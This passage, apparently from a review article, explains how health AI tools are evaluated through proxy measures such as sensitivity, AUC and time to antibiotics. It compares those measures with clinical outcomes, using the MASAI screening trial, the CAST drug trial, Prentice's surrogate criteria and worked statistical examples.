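# Proxy Outcomes and Clinical Outcomes in the Evaluation of Health AI Tools

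## Proxies, clinical outcomes and the steps between them

Health AI tools are programs that take medical data, such as an X-ray image, a hospital record or a description of symptoms, and return a finding, a risk estimate or advice. A mammogram reader scores breast X-rays for signs of cancer. A risk alert checks hospital patients' records and warns staff when a patient's estimated chance of a dangerous event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), passes a set level. A chatbot built on a large language model answers questions from doctors or patients in ordinary language.

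Hospitals buy health AI tools in the hope that patients will live longer, or feel and function better. Evaluators rarely measure these outcomes directly, because deaths take years to accumulate and a tool changes the care of only some of the patients it assesses. Most studies instead report measures that are quicker to collect, such as how often the tool is right, how many cancers it finds, or whether doctors do better on test cases when they have it. Showing that a gain on one of these measures means better health for patients requires separate evidence.

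### Measures of accuracy

The basic measures are all calculated from one table of counts. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. In the AI group of 53,043 women, radiologists recalled 1,110 for further tests, and 338 of those had cancer. The trial counted interval cancers as misses, meaning cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in this group, or about 82, and the remaining counts in the table can be found by subtraction.

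| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 338 of 420, or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 51,851 of 52,623, or 98.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Of the 1,110 women recalled, 338 had cancer, so it is about 30%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the disease, here 99.8%.

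Seven in ten recalled women had no cancer, despite a specificity of 98.5%, because so many healthy women go through screening. Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If cancer were ten times as common in this group, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the positive predictive value would be above 80%. A tool's predictive value can therefore change when it is used on patients other than those it was tested on. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms. Developers can check its answers only in patients who also had a heart ultrasound. The disease is not equally common among everyone who has an electrocardiogram, so the predictive value may not hold for the wider group.

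The table above records a single cut-off, recall or no recall. Most AI tools produce a score, and every choice of threshold on that score gives a different table. Plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it (AUC, or AUROC) is probably the most quoted figure in medical AI. It has a plain meaning, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, set out: pick at random one person with the disease and one without, and the AUC is the probability that the model scores the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only two possible "scores", as in the table, the sum is short enough to do by hand, counting a tie as half:

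$$0.805 \times 0.985 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.805 \times 0.015 + 0.195 \times 0.985) \approx 0.895$$

This is just the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high even when a model's estimates would lead to terrible decisions. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its estimates were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below the 10% threshold that specialists often recommend for advanced surgery. The altered model would have poor calibration, meaning that its estimated probabilities would not match observed frequencies. The threshold also reflects a judgement about harm, since operating at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced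 operations for each one that a patient needed. The AUC does not include that trade-off, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful. They recommend also reporting a measure such as net benefit, which weights false positives against true positives. Net benefit is an improvement, but clinicians must supply the weights, and it assumes the value of treatment without measuring what happened to patients.

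### Outcomes and their substitutes

A clinical outcome is usually defined as one that describes how a person "feels, functions or survives". Examples include survival, pain, the ability to climb stairs and quality of life. The definition comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), a glossary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain together.

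A proxy outcome is anything that evaluators measure in place of a clinical outcome, whether or not anyone has shown a link between the two. Sensitivity, for example, becomes a proxy outcome when someone offers it as a reason to expect fewer deaths. A process measure records what clinicians do, such as whether they reached the correct diagnosis or prescribed a suitable drug. It is still a proxy, but it is closer to the clinical outcome. A valid surrogate is a proxy with evidence that an intervention's effect on it predicts the intervention's effect on the clinical outcome. *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) lists blood pressure and LDL cholesterol among its examples of validated measures that regulators have used to approve drugs.

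The literature uses these terms less consistently. Ciani and colleagues found that definitions of a surrogate endpoint vary, and that "proxy", "substitute" and "early" endpoint are all used as other names for it. The FDA-NIH glossary grades surrogates by how much support they have: "candidate" while still under evaluation, "reasonably likely" when there is a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and "validated" when clinical data give strong evidence of prediction. A tool's accuracy fits awkwardly on that scale because the glossary's surrogates are nearly always biomarkers, which doctors measure in each patient, while accuracy measures such as sensitivity are calculated across a group of patients.

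Some outcomes fall between proxies and clinical outcomes, because patients can notice them but they also stand in for something later and worse. In trials of Alzheimer's drugs, a score for cognitive impairment matters to patients now and also substitutes for eventual institutional care or death. Ciani and colleagues asked clinicians, patients, regulators and others to classify such intermediate outcomes and found no consensus, though patients and health technology assessors seemed more willing than clinicians and regulators to call them surrogates. An interval cancer diagnosis also matters to the woman who receives it, but screening programmes count interval cancers largely because of what they may imply for her survival.

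### From a test result to a patient's health

Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, describe the route from a test to a patient's health as a test-treatment pathway. Someone carries out the test. A clinician considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, and chooses a treatment, which the patient then receives. The test can affect health by changing any of these steps.

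Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, proposed six levels for judging medical images. The levels classify studies by how far along this route they measure effects. Researchers have since adapted the levels to AI, and the table applies them to the three kinds of tool.

| Level | Mammogram reader | Sepsis alert | Chatbot for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Same score on a repeated image | Complete and timely data | Same answer to the same question |
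| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | AUC, predictive value | Score on written diagnostic cases |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists' performance with and without AI | Earlier suspicion of sepsis | Doctors' diagnoses with and without the chatbot |
| 4. Treatment decisions | Biopsies and operations | Time to antibiotics | Prescriptions and referrals |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Deaths from breast cancer, quality of life | Survival, lasting disability | Symptoms, function, survival |
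| 6. Society | Cost per year of healthy life gained | The same | The same |

In the table, levels 1 and 2 contain proxies that describe the tool, levels 3 and 4 contain process measures, and clinical outcomes begin at level 5. A measure's position below level 5 does not by itself make it a valid surrogate for a clinical outcome. Time to antibiotics would become a valid surrogate if trials showed that alerts that shorten it also reduce deaths by a predictable amount. Biopsies and prescriptions would need similar evidence.

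The AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values of a tool working alone are all level 2 measures. So are a chatbot's examination mark and the Dice score, which measures how well the outline that software draws around a tumour overlaps with an expert's. A study in which radiologists read the same images with and without AI reaches level 3. The interval-cancer rate is harder to classify. Measuring it requires following women for two years, so it resembles a patient outcome, but those 82 cancers are the false negatives in the two-by-two table and are used there mainly to calculate sensitivity.

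Most published evidence is at the lower levels of the scale. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed 173 AI products that had European certification as of March 2023. A third had no peer-reviewed evidence. Among the 421 papers new to the review since 2020, 57% addressed accuracy and about 24% addressed at least one of levels 3 to 6, a share that had barely changed since the earlier count. They group levels 3 to 6 together, so the share that measured patients' health must be smaller. Their search ended before the main MASAI results were published.

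Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which good performance at level 2 led to almost no improvement at level 3. The language model GPT-4 scored 92% on written diagnostic cases by itself. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

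Even when a test is accurate, doctors may not act on its results. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that shows metabolically active tissue, in patients with lung cancer referred for surgical staging. PET correctly identified patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but the proportion of patients who had chest surgery was the same with PET as without it. The investigators had recorded the further tests and decisions that followed each scan, and from these they found that surgeons preferred to confirm the result with the usual operative staging. Surgeons also kept to their habit of operating on patients at one particular stage, despite the scan results.

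A test can change treatment without clearly improving health. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds additional spots of breast cancer that conventional imaging misses, and some women have more extensive surgery as a result. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) point out that it was uncertain whether the extra surgery helped. They argue that an evaluator who counts a change in treatment as a benefit must assume both that the test is more accurate, so the changes are based on correct results, and that the changed treatment improves health. Sometimes better detection does lead to better health. In a trial of fluorescence cystoscopy, which makes bladder tumours glow under the camera, doctors found and treated more lesions at the first examination, and the cancer came back less often.

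The claim that each lower level is necessary looks weaker. A safer or faster test can help patients even if it is no more accurate than the one it replaces. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite a trial of a rapid test to show which antibiotics would work in patients who had caught pneumonia on a ventilator. The test gave definitive results 2.8 days sooner on average, and patients spent fewer days with fever and on the ventilator. Tests can also do harm even when their results are correct. Patients with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain afterwards than those who had only a consultation, perhaps because harmless irregularities on the film gave them a reason to think of themselves as ill. The six levels describe well enough how a tool can help patients by providing better information, but they are a poor guide to a tool whose main benefit is speed, or to one that worries people.

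### What a randomised trial adds

An accuracy study compares a tool's output with the truth about each patient. A randomised trial can compare what happens to patients when clinicians have the tool with what happens when they do not. Investigators randomly assign people to care with or without the tool, let clinicians act on its results, and measure outcomes after treatment.

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome if the clinicians have the tool and Y(0) the outcome if they do not. The benefit of the tool is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the patients it would serve. No one can observe both values for the same patient. However, random allocation makes the groups with and without the tool alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, so their average outcomes estimate the averages of Y(1) and Y(0). Joshi and colleagues point out that a deployed AI tool is an intervention on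 patients, because it works by changing decisions about them, and its value is therefore a causal effect. The AUC measures how well the tool predicts, not the effect of acting on its predictions.

Silent trials also have this limit. In a silent trial, a model runs on live hospital data but clinicians never see its output, so the output cannot affect care and the trial can test only the model's accuracy under realistic conditions. One such trial revealed that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had deteriorated, partly because the new patients differed in age from those in the training data. A before-after study goes further by asking clinicians for their plan before and after they see the model's result. However, Staub and colleagues observe that clinicians may write down their first plan less carefully when they know they can revise it.

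A trial can be well randomised and still measure only proxies, as MASAI did. Its primary outcome, the interval-cancer rate, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by the trial's preset margin. Sánchez notes that breast-cancer deaths were not an endpoint in any of the trial's three analyses. MASAI therefore gives strong evidence that AI support changed what screening found, but any effect on the women's survival remains an inference. Few investigators go on to measure clinical outcomes, partly because of the trial size required. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that trials of tests often need to be several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments to detect a difference in patient outcomes.

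### Proxy outcomes and proxy labels

The word "proxy" also appears in a well-known criticism of medical AI that concerns a different mistake. Developers train a predictive model to reproduce a recorded quantity, called the label. If the label is a poor stand-in for what they care about, the model will learn the wrong thing even if it predicts the label accurately.

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the following year's medical costs. It predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores,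 Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

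The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it would have passed a routine check of its predictions against actual costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validation tests as a target because it is reliable and well measured. The remedy was to change the label. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model predicting total cost and 26.7% in a model predicting active chronic conditions.

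A proxy label is a fault in what a model learns to predict, whereas a proxy outcome is a choice about how to judge the finished tool. Researchers can find a proxy label in existing records, as those who studied the cost algorithm did. Either can occur without the other. A model trained to read mammograms on biopsy-confirmed cancers has a sound label, but its developers may have measured only its AUC. Investigators could also run a trial of the cost algorithm that measured a clinical outcome, such as survival among the patients it selected.

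A better label would not have shown that the extra help worked either. Health systems used the scores because they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly, but even an algorithm that predicted need perfectly would not test it.

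## What makes a proxy a valid surrogate

A proxy that predicts patients' outcomes well can still mislead evaluators about whether an intervention helps. In the best-known case, the proxy was frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients who have these after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors expected several drugs that suppress the extra beats to prevent deaths.

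Investigators tested that expectation in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, they enrolled only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. They stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were expected to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only non-fatal events would have missed the danger. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

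### The surrogate paradox

The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but a drug that reduces extra beats can still be harmful. Suppose, in an invented example, that the risk of death over a year is 6% for patients with extra beats and 3% for patients without them. Suppose also that a drug cuts the share of patients with extra beats from 80% to 20%, but its toxicity adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

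| | Share with extra beats | Risk with extra beats | Risk without extra beats | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80% | 6% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Drug, as doctors hoped | 20% | 6% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Drug, with toxic effect | 20% | 10% | 7% | 7.6% |

In both the treated and untreated groups, patients with extra beats have a risk 3 points higher than patients without them. Comparing patients within either group does not reveal the treatment's toxic effect, because that effect is the same for patients with and without extra beats. Only a comparison of deaths between the randomised groups reveals it.

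Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has traced the paradox to three possible causes. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy, as in the table. The proxy and the outcome may share a cause, such as scarred heart muscle, so that their correlation exaggerates or even reverses the effect of changing the proxy. Or the treatment may improve the proxy in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it, while worsening it in people whose outcome does. For example, a cancer-detection tool might find many slow-growing tumours that earlier methods missed but overlook a few fast-growing ones, which would raise its sensitivity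 but might also increase deaths.

### The Prentice criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard for a surrogate in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, he defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the clinical outcome. Write Z for the treatment group, S for the proxy and T for the clinical outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four conditions that researchers usually take from his definition:

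| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the clinical outcome | P(T \| Z) ≠ P(T) |
| The treatment affects the proxy | P(S \| Z) ≠ P(S) |
| The proxy predicts the clinical outcome | P(T \| S) ≠ P(T) |
| The proxy captures the whole effect of the treatment | P(T \| S, Z) = P(T \| S) |

The most important condition is full capture, which means that two patients with the same value of the proxy have the same expected clinical outcome, whichever treatment they had. The invented heart drug easily meets the other three conditions but fails this one, because a patient without extra beats has a 3% risk of death off the drug and a 7% risk on it.

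Investigators can rarely verify these criteria. To confirm that the treatment affects the clinical outcome, they need a trial that measured that outcome in enough patients to detect an effect, which is the trial the proxy was supposed to replace. Full capture is even harder to verify because it means that a difference is exactly zero, and a small trial will usually fail to detect a difference whether or not one exists. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and most treatments do have some effect that a single measurement doesn't capture.

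Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same proxy value raises a further problem. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but the proxy is measured afterwards. Patients who have no extra beats without a drug may have healthier hearts than patients who needed the drug to suppress them. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore such common causes of the proxy and the outcome, so a proxy can satisfy full capture in the data without any causal link between the effects on the two. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describe the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

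One response is to measure how much of the treatment's effect the proxy captures, rather than require it to capture all of it. The *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) defines this proportion as the effect that passes through the proxy divided by the total effect. For the invented heart drug, suppressing extra beats lowers the risk by 1.8 points, but the total effect is a rise of 2.2 points, so the proportion is −0.82. A negative value is a clear warning. The proportion is harder to interpret when a drug's benefit and harm nearly cancel out, because dividing by a total effect close to zero can give almost any number.

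### Association across trials

The usual approach now is to pool many randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the clinical outcome, and to examine the association between the two at two levels. The individual-level association is whether patients with better proxy values also have better outcomes within a trial. The trial-level association is whether larger effects on the proxy go with larger effects on the outcome across trials. Judging a new intervention by a proxy requires the trial-level association. CAST illustrates that a proxy can have an individual-level association with the outcome without a trial-level one.

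This example uses six invented trials of sepsis alerts. In each one, investigators randomised patients to care with or without an alert and measured how much sooner patients received antibiotics and how many deaths the alert prevented per 1,000 patients. A negative number of deaths prevented means extra deaths.

| Trial | Minutes sooner | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 |
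| B | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 10 |
| F | 60 | 9 |

Let αᵢ be the effect on the proxy in trial i and βᵢ the effect on deaths. The best-fitting straight line through the six points is

$$\hat\beta = 0.2\,\alpha - 2$$

so each additional ten minutes goes with two more deaths prevented. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the six points from the line add up to 12, and their squared distances from the average of 5 add up to 82, which gives

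$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i(\beta_i-\hat\beta_i)^2}{\sum_i(\beta_i-\bar\beta)^2} = 1 - \frac{12}{82} \approx 0.85$$

A value of 1 would mean that this line perfectly predicts the effect on deaths from the effect on the proxy, and a value of 0 would mean that the line has no predictive value.

Even with an R-squared of 0.85, a hospital may not be able to tell from the proxy alone whether a new alert would prevent deaths. Suppose a seventh trial measures only the proxy and finds that patients receive antibiotics 25 minutes sooner. The line predicts 3 deaths prevented per 1,000, but the 95% prediction interval, which allows for both the scatter of the points and the uncertainty of the line, runs from about −2.3 to 8.3, so the alert might increase deaths. For a gain of 50 minutes, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 13.5, which excludes an increase in deaths.

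The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy for which the prediction interval excludes zero benefit. Here it is about 36 minutes. It is more useful than R-squared for planning because it is in the proxy's units and investigators can judge in advance whether a tool could realistically reach it. If no alert could plausibly save more than 20 minutes, time to antibiotics would be useless as a stand-in for deaths, however high the R-squared.

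This calculation treats each trial's results as exact, but real trials estimate both effects with error, and statisticians use models that allow for it. With only six trials, the R-squared is also imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.98. Suppose a seventh trial tests an alert that fires so often that staff give antibiotics to many patients without sepsis and attend less to everyone else. Patients receive antibiotics 60 minutes sooner, but there are 4 extra deaths per 1,000. Adding this trial lowers the R-squared from 0.85 to 0.07, and the prediction interval then includes harm however much sooner patients receive antibiotics.

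Simulations suggest that errors are common even with proper methods. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) simulated trials with a known strength of association, then applied a set of rules for approving a surrogate. The surrogate met the rules for full validation in about 5% of runs when the true trial-level association was only 0.3, and in 28% when it was 0.65. When the true value was 0.95 and validation was deserved, the surrogate met them in 75% of runs.

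Decision makers often work with less evidence than this. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) examined selected cancer-drug appraisals by NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals proposed 37 surrogates and explicitly reported a measure of association for 6 of them. One gave a trial-level R-squared of 0.777. Others relied on clinical opinion alone, or cited trial reports that contained no measure of association. A pooled figure can also hide differences between patients. *SurroPilot* (2026) cites cancer studies in which the link between surrogate and outcome varied substantially between molecular subgroups.

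Manyara and colleagues aim to make this reliance easier to see. By the estimates they cite, 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Their CONSORT-Surrogate guideline adapts nine items of the standard checklist for reporting trials and adds two. They ask investigators to state in the abstract that the primary outcome is a surrogate and to name the outcome it replaces. They also ask investigators to report whether participants were told about the surrogate, which they could not find any trial report that did well. The guideline doesn't specify a validation method, but they encourage investigators to collect the clinical outcome as a secondary measure, which would supply the data needed for trial-level analyses.

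### From drugs to AI tools

Statisticians developed these methods for drugs, and parts of them don't suit AI tools. Sensitivity and AUC describe groups of patients, so they have no individual-level association with clinical outcomes to estimate. Each trial contributes just one point to the analysis, and only if its investigators measured accuracy both with and without the tool. Process measures such as time to antibiotics fit better because they vary between patients.

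The larger obstacle is the small number of trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a systematic review, found 31 randomised trials published between 2017 and 2025. They tested different tools, and their endpoints ranged over clinical decisions, processes of care, diagnostic performance and patients' behaviour, so an analyst would probably have only a few trials to plot for any particular pair of proxy and clinical outcome. Most had short follow-up, and the reviewers judged only a quarter to be at low risk of bias. More than two-thirds reported a significant effect on the primary endpoint, usually a process measure. The pooled results showed significant effects on major cardiac events and systolic blood pressure, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome.

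It is also unclear which trials belong on the same plot. Two sepsis alerts with the same AUC may have much less in common than two drugs that lower cholesterol by the same mechanism, because an alert's effect depends on whom it flags, how often it interrupts staff and what they do next. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* noted that AI tools for reading electrocardiograms helped by different routes in different settings, and recommended that trials specify the expected route in advance and measure it. Software updates also mean that the tool in use may no longer be the version tested in the trials. Screening offers some candidate surrogates, such as the interval-cancer rate or the rate at which doctors find adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer), but a link to clinical outcomes that held for better endoscopes or more frequent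 screening would not necessarily hold for software.

### Surveys of diagnostic trials

Researchers have used trials of older tests, which far outnumber trials of AI, to study whether better accuracy generally leads to better health. *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis et al., 2014) covers 140 randomised trials with 153 comparisons between ways of testing. Patient outcomes improved significantly in 28 comparisons, or 18%.

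They then looked for links between levels. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Across trials, the size of the effect on patients correlated at −0.24 with the accuracy of the new test, 0.05 with the effect on further testing, and 0.18 with the effect on treatment. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Agreement between patient outcomes and management on the direction and significance of effects was barely better than chance. The accuracy result rests on little data, since a correlation of −0.24 with the reported P value of 0.51 would imply roughly ten trials.

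*Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2017) used a random sample of published reports, excluding screening, and found 103 diagnostic trials that measured at least one outcome important to patients. Of the 41 trials that reported mortality, one found a significant difference. If none of the tests had any effect, about two of the 41 would reach significance by chance, so this result is very weak evidence that the tests affected mortality. Of the 63 trials that reported morbidity, 11 found a significant effect, which is more than chance would explain.

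Some of those 11 "morbidity" effects were close to process measures. Five trials counted procedures that patients avoided, such as unnecessary chest operations, emergency caesareans or stomach pumping, and another counted successful discharge from hospital. Avoiding an operation matters to a patient, but it doesn't show that the patient was healthier a year later. In one of these trials, using PET scans before lung-cancer surgery reduced futile chest operations from 39 of 96 patients to 19 of 92. Yet in the trial Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues described, PET scans did not change how often surgeons operated.

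Trials of simpler prediction tools are no more informative about patients' health. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covers 27 trials of scores that doctors calculate from symptoms and basic tests. Most of the trials used a management decision as the primary outcome. Rules for sore throat reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%, and one trial also found milder symptoms. Rules for suspected appendicitis did not reduce the rate of perforation in the one trial that measured it.

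Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, raised two main objections to Siontis and colleagues. The first is that counting further tests and treatments is a poor way to measure whether decisions improved. An accurate test may lead doctors to treat different patients without changing how many they treat. The second is that the trials included tests that helped patients in ways other than through accuracy. In a trial of bedside ultrasound for injured patients, those who had the scan reached the operating theatre in 57 minutes on average instead of 166 and had fewer serious complications. They also had fewer CT scans, but that probably didn't affect their recovery.

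The other objection is that trials of diagnostic tests have to be large. Suppose that 20% of patients in a trial have the disease and that the new test detects an extra 20% of them. The new test then changes treatment for 20% × 20% = 4% of patients, and the other 96% fare the same with either test. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks calculate that this trial must be at least 25 times larger than one in which every patient's treatment changes. The minimum applies only if the unaffected patients have no bad outcomes. If they die or fall ill at the same rate as everyone else, their results add noise, and the multiple approaches 25 squared, or 625. The 49 trials of diagnostic tests in the survey had a median of 372 patients. In a trial of that size, a test that changed treatment for 4% of patients would affect about seven people in the new-test group.

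El Dib and colleagues' data support this objection. Of the 40 trials without a significant result for mortality, 2 were large enough to detect a 25% reduction in risk. For morbidity, 10 of 52 were. The surveys therefore can't show that better accuracy fails to help patients. Small trials also give noisy estimates, which make any true correlation look weaker. But treating accuracy as a valid surrogate requires positive evidence of a trial-level association, and trials this small can't provide that either. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks consider larger trials too costly and slow in many cases, so they mostly prefer linked evidence, in which analysts model each step from test to outcome separately. El Dib and colleagues instead conclude that adequately large trials are feasible and would probably find more significant differences, since 12 of the 103 trials found one despite their size.

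### AI scores as endpoints in drug trials

AI can also supply the proxy in a trial of something else, such as a drug. A drug company might have to wait ten years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart failure, but a model can estimate each patient's risk from an electrocardiogram within weeks. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Practice*, describes a proposal by Katherine Baicker and Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost algorithm, to train models on heart tracings, scans, laboratory results and clinical notes. The models would produce a "surrogate index", a predicted probability of the long-term outcome that should shift in proportion to the drug's true effect. Shaywitz calls the idea promising but unproven. Obermeyer has a commercial interest in it. He and Gossen disclose in *The reinvention of medicine with AI* that he is chief science officer of Dandelion Health, which has used AI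 predictions to estimate the heart benefits of GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and obesity treatments.

When a model learns the surrogate from data, researchers don't have to guess in advance which measurement matters. But the learned surrogate has the same problem as the one in CAST. The model learns which features of an electrocardiogram are associated with heart failure in the patients it was trained on, and a new drug may change either those features or the risk of heart failure without changing the other.

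Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, showed that two models can predict an outcome equally well but differ in how accurately they estimate a treatment's effect on it. They simulated patients whose outcome depended on two hidden characteristics, only one of which the treatment changed. Model A received an exact reading of the characteristic that the treatment changed and a slightly noisy reading of the other. Model B received the reverse. Each model explained 81% of the variation in outcome between patients, so a trial's sponsor could not have used predictive accuracy to choose between them. Yet Model A's estimate of the treatment effect was off by 0.01, while Model B's was too small by 0.22, or about a third of the true effect.

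They found a similar pattern in real data. They trained a model on electrocardiograms from the University of California, San Francisco to predict heart failure over 15 years, excluding patients who had taken either of two breast-cancer treatments, anthracyclines and trastuzumab. Both raise the risk of heart failure, but apparently by different mechanisms. Anthracyclines cause structural damage that is largely permanent, while trastuzumab blocks signalling pathways and its harm is thought to be reversible. The researchers compared the model's scores before and after treatment, then checked the change against an estimate based on patients' recorded outcomes. The scores captured the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab, so the same model, with a respectable average AUC of 0.847, was a better surrogate for one breast-cancer treatment than for the other. The check is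 imperfect because the recorded outcomes came from ordinary care without randomisation and only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab.

Dean and colleagues state the requirement in nearly the same form as Prentice's full-capture condition. Once the measurement is known, knowing whether the patient was treated must not help predict the outcome any further. Testing this requires outcomes from treated patients, which the measurement is supposed to make unnecessary. The assumption is safest when the software only automates a measurement that trials already use. For example, the FDA has accepted for use in drug trials a tool, AIM-MASH, that scores liver biopsies for a form of fatty liver disease. If the tool agrees with expert pathologists, it can replace their reading of the biopsy, but that agreement does not make the biopsy score a better surrogate.

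For other scores, Dean and colleagues suggest measuring the clinical outcome in a sample of treated patients and using it to correct the model's average error. In the simulation with Model B, using outcomes from 5% of patients reduced the error in the estimated effect from 0.22 to about 0.01. The confidence interval was less than half as wide as one based on those patients' outcomes alone. Even a poor surrogate could therefore make a trial smaller, provided the investigators also measured some clinical outcomes.

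## The argument from accuracy to patient benefit

Few AI tools have enough trials behind them to show whether accuracy is a valid surrogate for patients' health, so their supporters usually turn to linked evidence, which combines studies of how accurate the tool is, how clinicians respond to its results and how well the treatment works. *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests* (Merlin, Lehman and colleagues, 2013) examined the use of this approach in 89 evaluations for the Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises the Australian government on what to fund. Assessors used linked evidence in 96% of the evaluations. In the other 4%, they relied only on studies that followed patients from the test to the outcome.

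Applying the results of treatment trials to a new tool needs particular care, because those trials enrolled patients whom older tests had identified. It assumes that the new tool identifies the same sort of patients, which Merlin and colleagues call the transferability assumption. In about a third of the evaluations, assessors reviewed whether the test changed treatment but not whether the treatment works. Their usual reason was that the test found the same kind of patients as before, and doctors already knew that treatment helped those patients.

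For an AI tool, the whole argument needs five premises.

| Premise | Study that can support it | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
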